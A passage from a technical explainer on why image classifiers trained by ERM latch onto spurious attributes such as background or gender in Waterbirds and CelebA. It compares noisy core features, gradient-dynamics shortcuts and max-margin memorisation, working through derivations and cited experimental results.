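The spurious feature gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. This is the usual way to combine two noisy measurements, giving more weight to the more precise one. If the core feature has no noise, α is 1 and the spurious feature gets no weight. If both are equally noisy, each gets half the weight, and the loss is half what it would be with the core feature alone. If the noise in the core feature has four times the variance of the noise in the spurious one, the core feature gets a fifth of the weight.

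To test this on images, Ye and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. They trained ResNet-50 by ERM, retrained its last layer on data in which the attribute no longer predicted the label, and tested the model on correct labels. This procedure measures how well the representation captures the core feature. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 10%, worst-group accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.6% on Waterbirds and from 95.0% to 92.4% on CelebA.

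The labels used to retrain the last layer were noisy too, which could have lowered accuracy by itself. But when Ye and colleagues used features extracted without any labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed at about 93% at every noise level. The drop in accuracy therefore came mainly from the features ERM had learned. On Waterbirds, ERM training improved on the pretrained network's representation when there was no added noise, but made it worse once the noise reached 6%, just above the 5% of images in which the background doesn't match the bird. The theory predicts a change at about that point.

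The experiment shows that core noise can push a network towards the attribute, but not that the original datasets contain enough noise to explain the errors classifiers make on them. Ye and colleagues treat standard Waterbirds as having no core noise, yet ERM classifiers fail on it. Before adding noise to CelebA, they removed many of the non-blond women, which reduced the share of images where gender disagreed with hair colour from 42% to 6%. This made gender a far better guide to hair colour than in the usual task, but 10% label noise still lowered accuracy by less than three points.

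### Predictions about more training data

Under the first explanation, a larger training set with the same mix of people will not remove the error if the hair is noisy, because more photographs bring the network closer to a classifier that uses gender. But if the hair always determines the label, enough photographs should remove the error, because the best classifier then ignores gender. Adding only blond men, by contrast, changes the odds. If all four subgroups were equally common, hair evidence of 10 to 1 would give a 91% probability of blond for both men and women.

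Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt observed the noisy case in the Adult dataset, which records personal details of 48,842 people and whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Details such as age and education leave a lot of uncertainty about income. Training a linear classifier on more of the data improved its calibration but did not shrink the score gap between groups with the same income label.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) identifies two reasons a classifier may predict the more common class too often, only one of which fades with more data. The first is weak evidence, which affects even an ideal classifier. If 75% of examples belong to one class and the class averages are only half a standard deviation apart, an ideal classifier chooses that class about 99% of the time, and any correction would lower its accuracy. The second is that gradient descent on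 a small dataset gives too much weight to many weakly informative features. In simulations, this effect shrank as the training set grew. For a network that predicted CelebA's "attractive" label, dropping such features removed 95% of the excess predictions of the more common class without reducing accuracy, so at least in that task, most of the excess was not needed for average accuracy.

Networks can similarly exaggerate a link between an attribute and a label. In the CelebA test set, 20.2% of the women and 2.3% of the men are blond. The network from *Just Train Twice* classified 22.0% of the women and 1.8% of the men as blond, widening the gap from 17.9 to 20.2 percentage points. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) studied this effect under controlled conditions by inverting the colours of some images, more often in one class than in the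 other. The networks exaggerated the link mainly when the inversion was easier to recognise than the object, and they exaggerated it less when the training set was very small or very large. These results don't support only the first explanation, because explanations based on how compactly a network can encode its training data also predict that the size of the dataset matters.

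## Explanation two: training picks up the easier cue first

Even if the best possible classifier ignores gender, gradient descent may take a long time to reach it. According to the second explanation, the error comes from the order in which the network learns features. Using an attribute that is easy to detect and agrees with most labels lowers the loss quickly, so the network learns to depend on it first. By then the network classifies most training images correctly, so the gradients are small and it learns the core feature slowly.

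### The first step on four points

Nagarajan and colleagues study this process in about the smallest dataset that has all four subgroups. Each example is two numbers. The core number x_c equals the label, +1 or −1. The spurious number x_s is +B or −B, and its sign matches the label's with probability p. In Waterbirds, x_c corresponds to the bird, x_s corresponds to the background, and p is 0.95. The constant B is the size of the spurious number relative to the core number.

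The core number is enough to classify every example. If training never ends, gradient descent approaches the largest-margin solution, which gives the spurious number no weight. Any weight the spurious number has must therefore come from the path training takes.

Consider a linear classifier, f(x) = w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s, that starts with both weights at zero. Every margin is then zero, so the logistic loss gives every example the same factor, 1/(1 + e⁰) = 1/2. The first step moves each weight by η/2 times the average product of the label and the input number:

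w_c = (η/2) · 1

w_s = (η/2) · [pB − (1−p)B] = (η/2) · (2p−1)B

To get the margins, multiply these weights by the inputs again, which turns B into B²:

majority margin = (η/2) · [1 + (2p−1)B²]

minority margin = (η/2) · [1 − (2p−1)B²]

If (2p−1)B² is greater than 1, the first step makes the classifier wrong about every minority example. The table gives the results in units of η/2.

| p | B | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority margin | Minority margin |
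|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.6 | −2.6 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With p = 0.95, the minority margin changes sign at B = 1.05. At B = 1 it starts barely positive and stays positive throughout training. At B = 2 it starts negative and, with a step size of 0.1, falls to about −1.1 after roughly 40 steps. It becomes positive only after a little over 200 steps, whereas the majority examples are classified correctly from the first step.

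The hair-colour task also has unequal classes. A classifier with a bias term b, a constant added to every score, lowers b in the first step because 85% of the CelebA training images are not blond. With the CelebA counts, the margins after one step, again in units of η/2, are:

| Subgroup | Margin after one step |
|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 1 + 0.70 − 0.10·B² |
| Non-blond men | 1 + 0.70 + 0.10·B² |
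| Blond women | 1 − 0.70 + 0.10·B² |
| Blond men | 1 − 0.70 − 0.10·B² |

B is how strongly gender shows in the image compared with hair colour. Nobody has measured it on this scale. The classifier gets blond men wrong once B exceeds 1.7. Non-blond women also lack the usual pairing of gender and hair, but the classifier gets them wrong only when B exceeds 4.1, because the bias works in their favour. The calculation fits the accuracies measured on real networks, which are low for blond men and high for non-blond women.

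### Why the early weight lasts

On the four points, majority examples push the spurious weight up and minority examples push it down. Once the classifier fits the majority examples, their factors become small and the upward push weakens. But the minority examples make up only 5% of the data, and their factors shrink too as the core weight grows. The spurious weight settles where the two pushes balance. When margins are large, the factor 1/(1 + e^margin) is close to e^(−margin), and the balance is

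p · e^(−w_c − B·w_s) = (1−p) · e^(−w_c + B·w_s)

The core weight cancels, which leaves

B · w_s = ½ · ln(p/(1−p))

For p = 0.95 this is 1.47, and it stays there however long training continues. The core weight keeps growing, but only in proportion to ln t, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, because the gradients get smaller as the margins get larger. The spurious part of the score therefore shrinks relative to the core part only as fast as 1/ln t. With the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves much like the logistic loss at large margins, the spurious part is about 24% as large as the core part at t = 1,000 and 11% at t = 1,000,000.

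Nagarajan and colleagues prove a more general version for linear classifiers trained with the exponential loss. It covers tasks where the core feature consists of many numbers, provided that the largest-margin solution ignores the attribute. Up to constant factors, the ratio of the spurious part to the core part lies between

ln[(1+p) / (1+√(p(1−p)))] / ln t and ln[p/(1−p)] / ln t

Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and rise with p, so a stronger correlation influences the weights for longer. In a simulation with the logistic loss, 2,048 examples and B = 1, the spurious share of the weights levelled off at a higher value for larger p, even after long training.

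The classifier eventually gets all four training points right despite the leftover weight, but that weight can still cause errors on new examples with weaker core evidence. Suppose a new minority example, such as a photo of a blond man in poor light, has a core number of only 0.2. Its margin is 0.2·w_c − 1.47, which is negative until the core weight exceeds 7.4. With the exponential loss, this happens at t ≈ 3,600, whereas the minority examples in the training set are classified correctly from t ≈ 10. Between those times, the classifier makes no training errors but misclassifies the new example, which it would classify correctly if the attribute had its usual value.

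### Copying the majority examples

Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether group sizes alone can have this effect in neural networks by building two datasets from the same images. In the control dataset, every image appeared twice, once with a spurious feature that agreed with its label and once with one that disagreed. For the second dataset, they copied the agreeing half until it outnumbered the other half by 10 to 1. The copies contain nothing new, so they leave the largest-margin solution unchanged and only give the majority more weight in the average loss.

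In one task, a fully connected network sorted handwritten digits into two classes, and each image had an extra channel whose pixels were all on or all off. In the other, a ResNet classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a coloured line added to each image. At test time, Nagarajan and colleagues varied the strength of the spurious feature and how often it agreed with the label. In both tasks, the network trained on the 10 to 1 dataset was more vulnerable to these changes.

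An explanation that depends only on which images are in the training set can't account for this difference. The first explanation still could, at least in part, because copying also changes the odds. In the second dataset, the attribute predicts its usual label with odds of 10 to 1, so a network that was unsure about an image would lower its training loss by using the attribute. This is a bigger concern for the photographs than for the digits, because the network trained on photographs had only 5,000 distinct images to learn from and its overall accuracy was low.

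### Gradient starvation

The loss of gradient from well-fitted examples also slows learning of the core feature. Every majority image of a waterbird shows both a waterbird and water, so the network could learn about both from it. But once the network can use the background to classify the image with a large margin, the image contributes little to further learning. Researchers call this gradient starvation, after work by Pezeshki and colleagues on networks that fit their training data using some useful features and fail to learn the others.

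A result in *Complexity Matters* gives the size of the slowdown in an idealised case. One part of a network has already learned the best possible rule based on the attribute alone, and the rest has yet to learn the core feature. For p = 0.95, that rule's score has size 2.94, as calculated earlier for Waterbirds, which gives majority examples a factor of 0.05 and minority examples a factor of 0.95. The total gradient available for the core feature is therefore proportional to

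0.95 · 0.05 + 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.095

Without the attribute, every factor would start at 0.5, so the network learns the core feature at 19% of the normal rate. The general formula for this fraction is 4p(1−p):

| Share of examples in the majority | Gradient for the core feature, compared with no correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

The two terms of the sum are equal, so the 5% of examples that break the pattern now contribute half of the remaining total. The network keeps learning the core feature, but more slowly. This slowdown begins sooner when the attribute is easier to learn.

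### The same condition in other networks

The condition (2p−1)B² > 1 comes from a linear classifier with two inputs, but similar conditions hold for some neural networks. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, study a mathematical limit in which a network is so wide that its internal features barely change during training. They assume that separate parts of the network process the core and spurious features, and that these features have strengths β_c and β_s. If

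β_s · (2p−1) > β_c

then early in training the expected margin is positive for majority examples and negative for minority ones. A strength here measures how fast a feature can change the network's output. On the four points the strengths are 1 and B², which gives the condition derived above.

Fazla and Hashemi checked their condition on toy data with inputs β_c·y and β_s·a, where y is the label and a is the attribute. They trained a linear model for many combinations of β_s/β_c and p, recorded the highest loss that any minority example reached, and report that the behaviour changed where the condition predicts. But β_c and β_s scale the inputs in this experiment, so by the derivation above the condition should use their squares. The two versions almost agree when the correlation is strong. At p = 0.95, the change should come at a ratio β_s/β_c of 1.11 without the squares and 1.05 with them.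 At p = 0.6, the predicted ratios are 5 and 2.2, so only tests at weak correlations can distinguish the two versions.

Their analysis also covers examples whose features differ in strength. In that case, a minority example is misclassified at first only if its attribute is strong enough compared with its core feature. In the hair-colour task, a network could therefore classify some blond men correctly early on, such as those with very bright hair or a less typically male appearance, while still misclassifying the rest.

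*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a small convolutional network whose features change during training. Each artificial image has three patches in any order, one with the core feature, one with the spurious feature and one with noise. The hidden units cube their inputs, so a weight x grows by roughly η·A·x² at each step, and larger weights grow faster. The coefficient A is about β_c³ for the core feature and at least β_s³(2p−1) for the spurious one.

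This kind of growth turns a moderate advantage into a very large one. If the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature and p is 0.95, its coefficient in the growth equation is at least 7.2 times as large. If the two weights start equal, the spurious weight in this idealised equation heads towards infinity before the core weight has grown by more than 16%. Deng and colleagues prove that at the end of this early stage the network predicts from the attribute alone, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. They also find that if the core feature is stronger, the network learns it quickly even when the groups are unequal. In this model, a rare subgroup therefore leads to the early error only if the attribute is also easier for the network to use.

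### Core features that a network has to construct

In these examples the core feature is a single number or a fixed pattern. Recognising a waterbird is harder than that, because the network has to combine many pixels that mean little on their own. The experiments in *Complexity Matters* imitate this with inputs made up of n numbers, each +1 or −1. In one of them the core feature is the product of ten of these numbers, the spurious feature is the product of four others, and the two agree in 90% of the examples. A product of this kind, called a parity, is hard to learn because changing any one of its numbers flips the result. At the start of training, the gradient on the spurious inputs exceeds the gradient on the core inputs by a factor of roughly

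(2p−1) · n^((c−s)/2)

where c and s count the numbers in the core and spurious products. With c = 10 and s = 4, the second part of the factor is n³. It plays the same role as B² on the four points, but it can be far larger.

A two-layer network with 100 hidden units behaved as this formula suggests. It first relied on the four-number product and learned the ten-number product much later. The delay in learning the core feature changed little as the correlation strengthened up to a certain point, then increased sharply. Even a spurious product almost as complex as the core one slowed learning. But when the two products agreed in 99% of the examples, the network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

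Some hidden units still responded to the spurious feature after this had happened, while others took up the core feature. At an agreement of about 60%, the spurious-feature units weakened over time, but at high agreement they kept most of their weight.

The order of learning was also less clear-cut for staircase functions, another kind of feature. A staircase function adds up products of increasing length (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on), and its output indicates whether the sum is negative. A network can learn it one term at a time, and in the experiments the network learned parts of the core and spurious staircases at the same time. The learning curves for staircases look more like those of real datasets than the curves for parities do. It is therefore a simplification, even in artificial data, to say that a network learns the attribute first and then the core feature.

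### A proof for the XOR task

*Complexity Matters* proves its results only for separate stages of training, with assumptions about how each stage begins. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a network from its random initial weights to the end of training. Each input consists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so a linear classifier can't use them. The third number is the spurious attribute, which matches the label in a fraction p of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

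The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. It is trained on fresh examples at every step, so it has no fixed training set to memorise. Without the spurious attribute, such a network learns XOR in about log(d)/η steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the correlation is extreme, after about this many steps the majority accuracy tends to 1 and the minority accuracy tends to 0 as d grows.

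Training goes through three phases:

- In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the attribute takes the same sign as that unit's output weight. From then on, every unit moves the score towards the label that the attribute suggests.
- The weights on the attribute then grow exponentially for about log(log d)/η steps. The core weights also grow by a constant factor per step, but they receive an additional push that is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network predicts from the attribute alone.
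- In the last phase, which takes up most of training, majority examples have a positive margin and minority examples have a negative one of about the same size. The attribute's weights keep growing, but more slowly. The growth of the core weights falls exponentially as the majority margin rises.

"Extreme" here means that the minority share, 1−p, is much smaller than 1/log d, so it must shrink to zero as the number of inputs, d, grows. A fixed share of 5%, as in Waterbirds, does not meet this condition for large d. The proof needs this assumption only in the last phase, where it requires that the attribute's weights never fall. With a fixed minority share, these weights would stop growing once the margin reached ln(p/(1−p)), which is again 2.94 for a 5% minority. If they went past this point, they would start to fall, leaving more gradient for the core feature.

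LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation, but no full proof, for a fixed minority share. The simulations used 100 inputs and ten hidden units. With a minority share of 10%, the attribute still suppressed the core feature. With larger shares, the weights on the attribute rose and then fell, and several units began to learn XOR around step 500. With a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly, though some units still responded to the attribute.

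The calculation follows a single hidden unit and ignores how the growing core weight affects the margins. If the core weight starts at s₀, it overtakes the attribute's weight at time

τ = ln(√γ / s₀) / [2p(1−p) · γ], with γ = ln(p/(1−p))

Time is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size. For s₀ = 0.01, the core feature overtakes at τ ≈ 18 with a 5% minority, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%. The term 2p(1−p), which was 0.095 in the earlier example, is the total gradient left for the core feature.

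The theorem is consistent with the experiment in *Complexity Matters* where the network learned the core feature despite 99% agreement. The theorem covers a limited number of steps and a minority that shrinks to nothing, while the experiment kept the minority at 1% and continued training. Together, the results suggest that an unlimited supply of new examples would eventually correct the error, and that this would take longer with a smaller minority. But image datasets are limited, and in *Complexity Matters* slower learning of the core feature also led to worse results when the dataset was small.

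### Evidence from photographs

Fazla and Hashemi trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to study the order in which a real network learns cues. Every few epochs, they measured its average score on landbirds on land, using the full images, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The score for the backgrounds approached its final value much sooner than the score for the birds. The second explanation predicts this, but the measurement covers only one majority subgroup, and a bird cut out of its background is an unusual input for a network trained on complete photographs.

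Sagawa and colleagues found low worst-group accuracy after one pass through the training data, which also fits this explanation. The result is stronger evidence for Waterbirds, where the network behaved much like a rule based on background, than for CelebA. On CelebA, a network that had learned only that most people are not blond would also misclassify blond men. To show that the network learned gender first, an experiment would have to find much higher accuracy on blond women than on blond men at the same early stage.

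In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), Joshi, Xue and colleagues varied how early a network learns the attribute. They made two versions of a four-class image dataset, one with a spurious feature that networks learn quickly and one with a more varied spurious feature that takes longer to learn. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 21.9% with the fast feature and 29.3% with the slow one, while average accuracy was about 96% in both. The difference is in the direction that the second explanation predicts, but it is small compared with the remaining gap between worst-group and average accuracy, and the standard deviation for the fast version was 3.5 points.

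The timing had a clearer effect on *Just Train Twice*, which gives the first network's misclassified images more weight in a second round of training. Its worst-group accuracy was 63.5% with the fast feature and 55.8% with the slow one. The method works best when the first network misclassifies mostly minority images. Joshi and colleagues found that such methods identify the groups less accurately when the attribute takes longer to learn.

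In both versions the network still learned the attribute before the core feature, as Joshi and colleagues intended. The comparison therefore doesn't test the second explanation's most distinctive prediction, which concerns attributes that a network learns after the core feature. If the network already classified most images by the core feature, those images would provide little gradient for learning the attribute, and the network should misclassify the minority much less often. In some tasks, a network might learn age or ethnicity after the core feature, since recognising either can require subtle details of a face.

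The proofs also start from zero or small random weights, whereas most experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds use pretrained networks, and the order in which these learn cues depends partly on what they can already recognise. Under standard training, Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA network eventually fitted nearly all of its training images of blond men. The second explanation can account for the network's errors on new images of blond men only if the network fitted the training images without learning enough about blond hair in general.

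## Explanation three: the cheapest way to fit every example is to memorise the exceptions

Under standard training, the CelebA network that Sagawa and colleagues tested in 2019 correctly classified nearly all of its training images of blond men but misclassified most new ones. According to the third explanation, the network had memorised those training images. A large network can fit its training set in many ways, and training favours solutions with small weights. If an attribute already gives the right answer for most images, using it and memorising the few exceptions can take smaller weights than using a core feature that works for every image.

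### The separator with the smallest weights

Suppose a linear classifier f(x) = w·x can classify every training example correctly, so that the data are linearly separable. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then turns the weights towards the max-margin solution, the one with the largest possible smallest margin for weights of a given size. Doubling all the weights doubles all the margins, so the same solution has a second definition:

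minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

Here ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights, and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. The max-margin solution is therefore the separator with the smallest norm, and we can rank solutions by ‖w‖², with the lowest being best.

Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The reason lies in the shape of the loss. At large margins, an example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−margin). When one example has a margin of 10 and another has a margin of 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. Late in training, only the examples closest to the decision boundary still move the weights, and these are the examples that determine the max-margin solution.

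As on the four points, the approach is very slow, with the difference in direction shrinking only in proportion to 1/log t.

### Why reweighting leaves the solution unchanged

A common remedy for unequal subgroups is to divide each example's loss by its subgroup's share of the training set, so that all subgroups count equally. In CelebA, one blond man then counts as much as 52 non-blond women. But on separable data, this reweighting does not change the solution that gradient descent approaches.

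At large margins, multiplying an example's loss by 52 has the same effect as lowering its margin by ln 52, or about 3.9:

52 · e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − 3.9))

The margins grow without limit, while the shift stays at 3.9 and matters less and less. The second definition of the max-margin solution leads to the same conclusion, because it requires a margin of at least 1 on every example, whether the example counts once or 52 times.

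*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) gives this as the reason that upweighting or copying rare examples has limited success in overparameterised models.

Synthetic examples that lie between two real ones of the same class don't help a linear classifier either, because a point between two examples with margins of at least 1 also has a margin of at least 1. Removing examples, however, can change the solution because it removes margin requirements.

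These results describe the end point of training, which real training may not reach. At a margin of 7, the logistic loss is below 0.001, but a shift of 3.9 is still more than half the margin. Reweighting also matters when a model can't fit every example or when a penalty keeps its weights small.

### What it costs to memorise an example

In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues use a simple model to show how a preference for small weights can lead to errors on a minority. Each example consists of three kinds of numbers:

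- The core number is the label, +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_core.
- The spurious number is the attribute, +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_spu.
- The N noise numbers have nothing to do with the label or the attribute. Their squares add up to about σ²_noise.

When N is much larger than the number of examples, the noise numbers of any two examples form almost perpendicular vectors. The classifier can then memorise an example by adding a multiple α of that example's noise vector to its weights. This changes the example's score by α·σ²_noise and hardly affects the score of any other example, in training or testing.

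Raising one margin by m in this way takes α = m/σ²_noise and adds m²/σ²_noise to the squared norm of the weights. Because the vectors are nearly perpendicular, the increases for different examples add up, so the total grows with the number of memorised examples.

If the spurious number has little noise, a classifier that uses only that number fits the majority but has to memorise the minority. A classifier that uses only the core number treats both groups alike, but it has to memorise every example whose core number has the wrong sign. These make up a share Φ(−1/σ_core) of the examples, or 16% when σ_core is 1. With 1,000 examples, 50 of them in the minority, the first classifier memorises 50 examples and the second about 160. Doubling the dataset without changing its mix doubles both counts, so using the spurious number still requires less memorising.

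The count is only a guide, because some margins need a larger correction than others. If the spurious number has no noise and σ²_noise is 1, the lowest cost is about 190 for a classifier of the first kind and about 460 for one of the second. The max-margin solution can combine the two numbers, which lowers the cost to about 140. The table compares how often this combined solution and the Bayes-optimal classifier for the same mix would misclassify new minority examples, with the combined solution taken in the limit of very many noise numbers.

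| Minority examples per 1,000 | Minority error, max-margin solution | Minority error, Bayes-optimal classifier | Minority error, Bayes-optimal classifier after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 100% | 90% | 16% |
| 50 | 79% | 68% | 16% |
| 200 | 39% | 38% | 16% |
| 500 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Without reweighting, the second and third columns are so similar that a high error on the minority would fit the first explanation almost as well as the third. This is why Puli and colleagues object to the model. Its core number is noisy, so even the best possible (Bayes-optimal) classifier uses the attribute. Reweighting separates the two explanations. It makes the attribute uninformative, so the Bayes-optimal classifier stops using it and has a minority error of only 16%. The max-margin solution doesn't change, and its minority error is 79% when 50 of the 1,000 examples are in the minority.

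### A guaranteed failure under extreme conditions

The main theorem of Sagawa and colleagues states that, with enough noise numbers, the max-margin solution has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. A classifier that guessed at random would have an error of 1/2. The theorem requires all of the following:

- The minority makes up at most 1 in 2,001 examples and has at least 100 members, so the training set has at least 200,100 examples.
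- The core number has a noise variance of at least 1.
- The spurious number has a noise variance of at most 1/(16·log(100·n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples. For the smallest permitted dataset, this is a standard deviation of about 0.06.
- σ²_noise is at most n_maj/600², or about 0.56 for the smallest permitted dataset.

Neither image dataset meets the first condition. The share of blond men in CelebA is 17 times the permitted maximum, and the minority share in Waterbirds is 100 times the maximum. The proof relies on these constants, but they don't mark the point where the problem begins. In the simplified calculation above, the error was already 79% with a 5% minority.

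The theorem also covers a model with no noise numbers, which can't memorise anything. Reweighted training brings this model's worst-group error below 1/4 as the dataset grows, if the minority share is exactly 1 in 2,001, the core noise has variance 1 and the spurious number has no noise. Under the same conditions, the model trained with ERM, without reweighting, approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier, which would misclassify 99.7% of the minority. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with CelebA and Waterbirds, ERM also did badly on the worst group at every model size tested. Memorisation may explain why reweighting fails in large models, but ERM can fail even when the model can't memorise.

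Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their model depends on the core feature being noisier than the spurious one. They suggest another possibility, in which an accurate rule based on the core feature exists but needs large weights.

### A perfect core feature that needs large weights

The four-point dataset from the second explanation has a perfect core feature, and its max-margin solution ignores the attribute. Its examples set only two requirements:

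majority: w_c + B·w_s ≥ 1

minority: w_c − B·w_s ≥ 1

Adding the inequalities gives w_c ≥ 1, and the solution with the smallest weights is w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. This holds however rare the minority is, as long as the training set contains at least one example of each kind.

Nagarajan and colleagues show that the result changes when some examples are harder than others. Suppose B is 1, the hardest majority example has a core number of only 0.1 times its label, and the hardest minority example has 0.5 times its label. Using the core number alone takes a weight of 10, at a cost of 100. The max-margin solution instead has w_c = 3.33 and w_s = 0.67, at a cost of about 11.6. The attribute supplies most of the margin for the hardest majority example, so the core weight can be much smaller. But a new minority example with a core number of 0.1 times its label has a margin of

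0.1 · 3.33 − 0.67 = −0.33

The classifier gets it wrong, although the core number alone would have given the right answer.

A hard example is more likely to be in a large subgroup than in a small one. CelebA has 16 times as many training images of blond women as of blond men, so most of its badly lit photographs of blond hair probably show women. A classifier can learn to label those photographs correctly by relying partly on gender, and then misclassify a badly lit photograph of a blond man.

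Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance geometric skew. They measure it by comparing two sets of weights, both of which use only the core features. The first, w_min, is the smallest set that gives every minority example a margin of at least 1. The second, w_all, is the smallest set that does so for the whole training set. With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and B = 1, the max-margin solution's weight on the spurious feature satisfies

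1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

apart from correction terms that are small when w_all is large. If fitting everyone takes much larger weights than fitting the minority, r is close to 0 and w_s is at least close to 1. Reversing the attribute of a majority example then takes about 2 off its margin, enough to make an original margin of 1 negative. If both tasks take equally large weights, r is 1 and w_s is 0.

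The lower bound is informative only when r is below 1/4. The proof gives a stronger version, with 2r in place of 2√r, which is informative for r up to about 1/2. In the example above, r is 0.2 and w_s is 0.67. The published lower bound gives 0.11, and the stronger version gives 0.59 with its correction term included.

The argument requires the weights to grow with the size of the dataset, which Nagarajan and colleagues observed but did not prove. They converted images of handwritten digits into 50,000 random features and found that the max-margin solution needed larger weights as they added training images. The same happened with two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. For neural networks, they measured how far the parameters moved from their initial values during training. This distance also grew with the number of images when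 the step size was fixed, but levelled off for a ResNet whose step size shrank.

Another of their experiments shows that a classifier can do worse on a rare group even when the attribute that defines the group is unrelated to the label. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs, choosing the tint independently of the animal, so that 99.9% of the training images were bluish and 0.1% were greenish. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points when every test image was greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the network used the difference between the blue and green channels. This difference is a copy of the image at about 90% of its original strength, with its sign reversed in greenish images. A feature that helps the network classify bluish pets therefore pushes it towards the wrong label for greenish ones. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

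### Memorisation with fewer parameters than examples

Large models are not the only ones that can combine an attribute with memorised exceptions. Puli and colleagues study the linear task described under the first explanation, now with d input numbers and a spurious number of +B or −B. They prove that if k of the n training examples are in the minority and

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ · k · log(3n), B > C₂ · √(d/k)

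for certain constants C₁ and C₂, then the max-margin solution has B·w_s > w_c with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), provided that n is large enough. The attribute then outweighs the core number, and the classifier is right on at most half of new minority examples.

The proof builds a cheap separator that does not use the core number at all. It fits the majority through the attribute and the minority through the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors. Each minority example is part of that sum, which raises its margin in proportion to d. The effect on any other example is random and grows only with √d. When d is much larger than k, the separator costs about

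4k/d + 1/B²

Using the core number alone always requires a squared weight norm of 1. With 20,000 examples, 10,000 input numbers, ten minority examples and B = 10, the formula gives a squared norm of 0.014, or about 0.02 after allowing for the random effects on the majority. A bound from the same proof implies that any separator relying at least as much on the core number as on the attribute has a squared norm of at least about 0.2. The classifier in this example has half as many parameters as training examples, yet the max-margin solution still relies mainly on the attribute.

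The formal guarantee requires far more data than this. The constants in the proof make C₁ greater than five million, so with fewer parameters than examples, the minority would have to be rarer than about one in 100 million. Puli and colleagues' simulation is far outside that range, with d equal to 300 and about 100 minority examples among the 1,000 used for training. The classifier in that simulation fitted all of its training data and was right on about 90% of new majority examples and about 30% of new minority ones.

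The argument behind the theorem does not explain this simulation. With k = 100 and d = 300, the formula gives a weight size of about 1.3, which is more than the core number alone requires. The max-margin solution could still combine the core number, the attribute and the noise in a way that needs smaller weights. But the failure might also come partly from the slow correction of early weights, as in the second explanation, because even a training loss of around 10⁻⁹, as reached here, does not guarantee that the weights are close to the max-margin direction.

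### Equal margins instead of large ones

A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, while one that relies on the attribute tends to give the majority larger margins. Puli and colleagues prove that in their linear task, if there are fewer input numbers than examples and all training margins are exactly equal, the classifier must use the core number alone. This is because equal margins impose more equations than there are weights, and random noise numbers can't satisfy them all.

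They therefore propose "margin control", a family of loss functions that penalise margins above a certain size. One version adds a penalty on the squared score to the logistic loss:

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) + λ·f(x)²

With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 and rises on either side. An image the network already classifies by a wide margin pulls the score back towards zero, whereas the ordinary loss would keep pushing the margin up. In the linear task, margin control reached 100% accuracy on the reversed data within 5,000 passes. It also worked for a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, while ordinary training left that network below 50%.

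The improvement was smaller on photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. Puli and colleagues used subgroup labels in the validation set to choose the training settings for the first two columns of results, and only class labels for the last two.

| Training loss | CelebA, subgroup labels | Waterbirds, subgroup labels | CelebA, class labels only | Waterbirds, class labels only |
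|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss (ERM) | 72.8% | 70.8% | 57.5% | 69.1% |
| With squared-score penalty | 81.4% | 80.5% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| Best of four margin-control losses | 82.8% | 80.5% | 76.7% | 78.7% |

ERM's 72.8% on CelebA is much higher than the usual 40% to 50%, though the standard deviation over the two runs was 9.4 points. Changing the step size and the penalty on the weights moved ERM's accuracy by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think large values of both keep the margins from growing and so have a similar effect to margin control. In their best ERM run, the loss was about 0.4 for both the majority and the minority, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.7.

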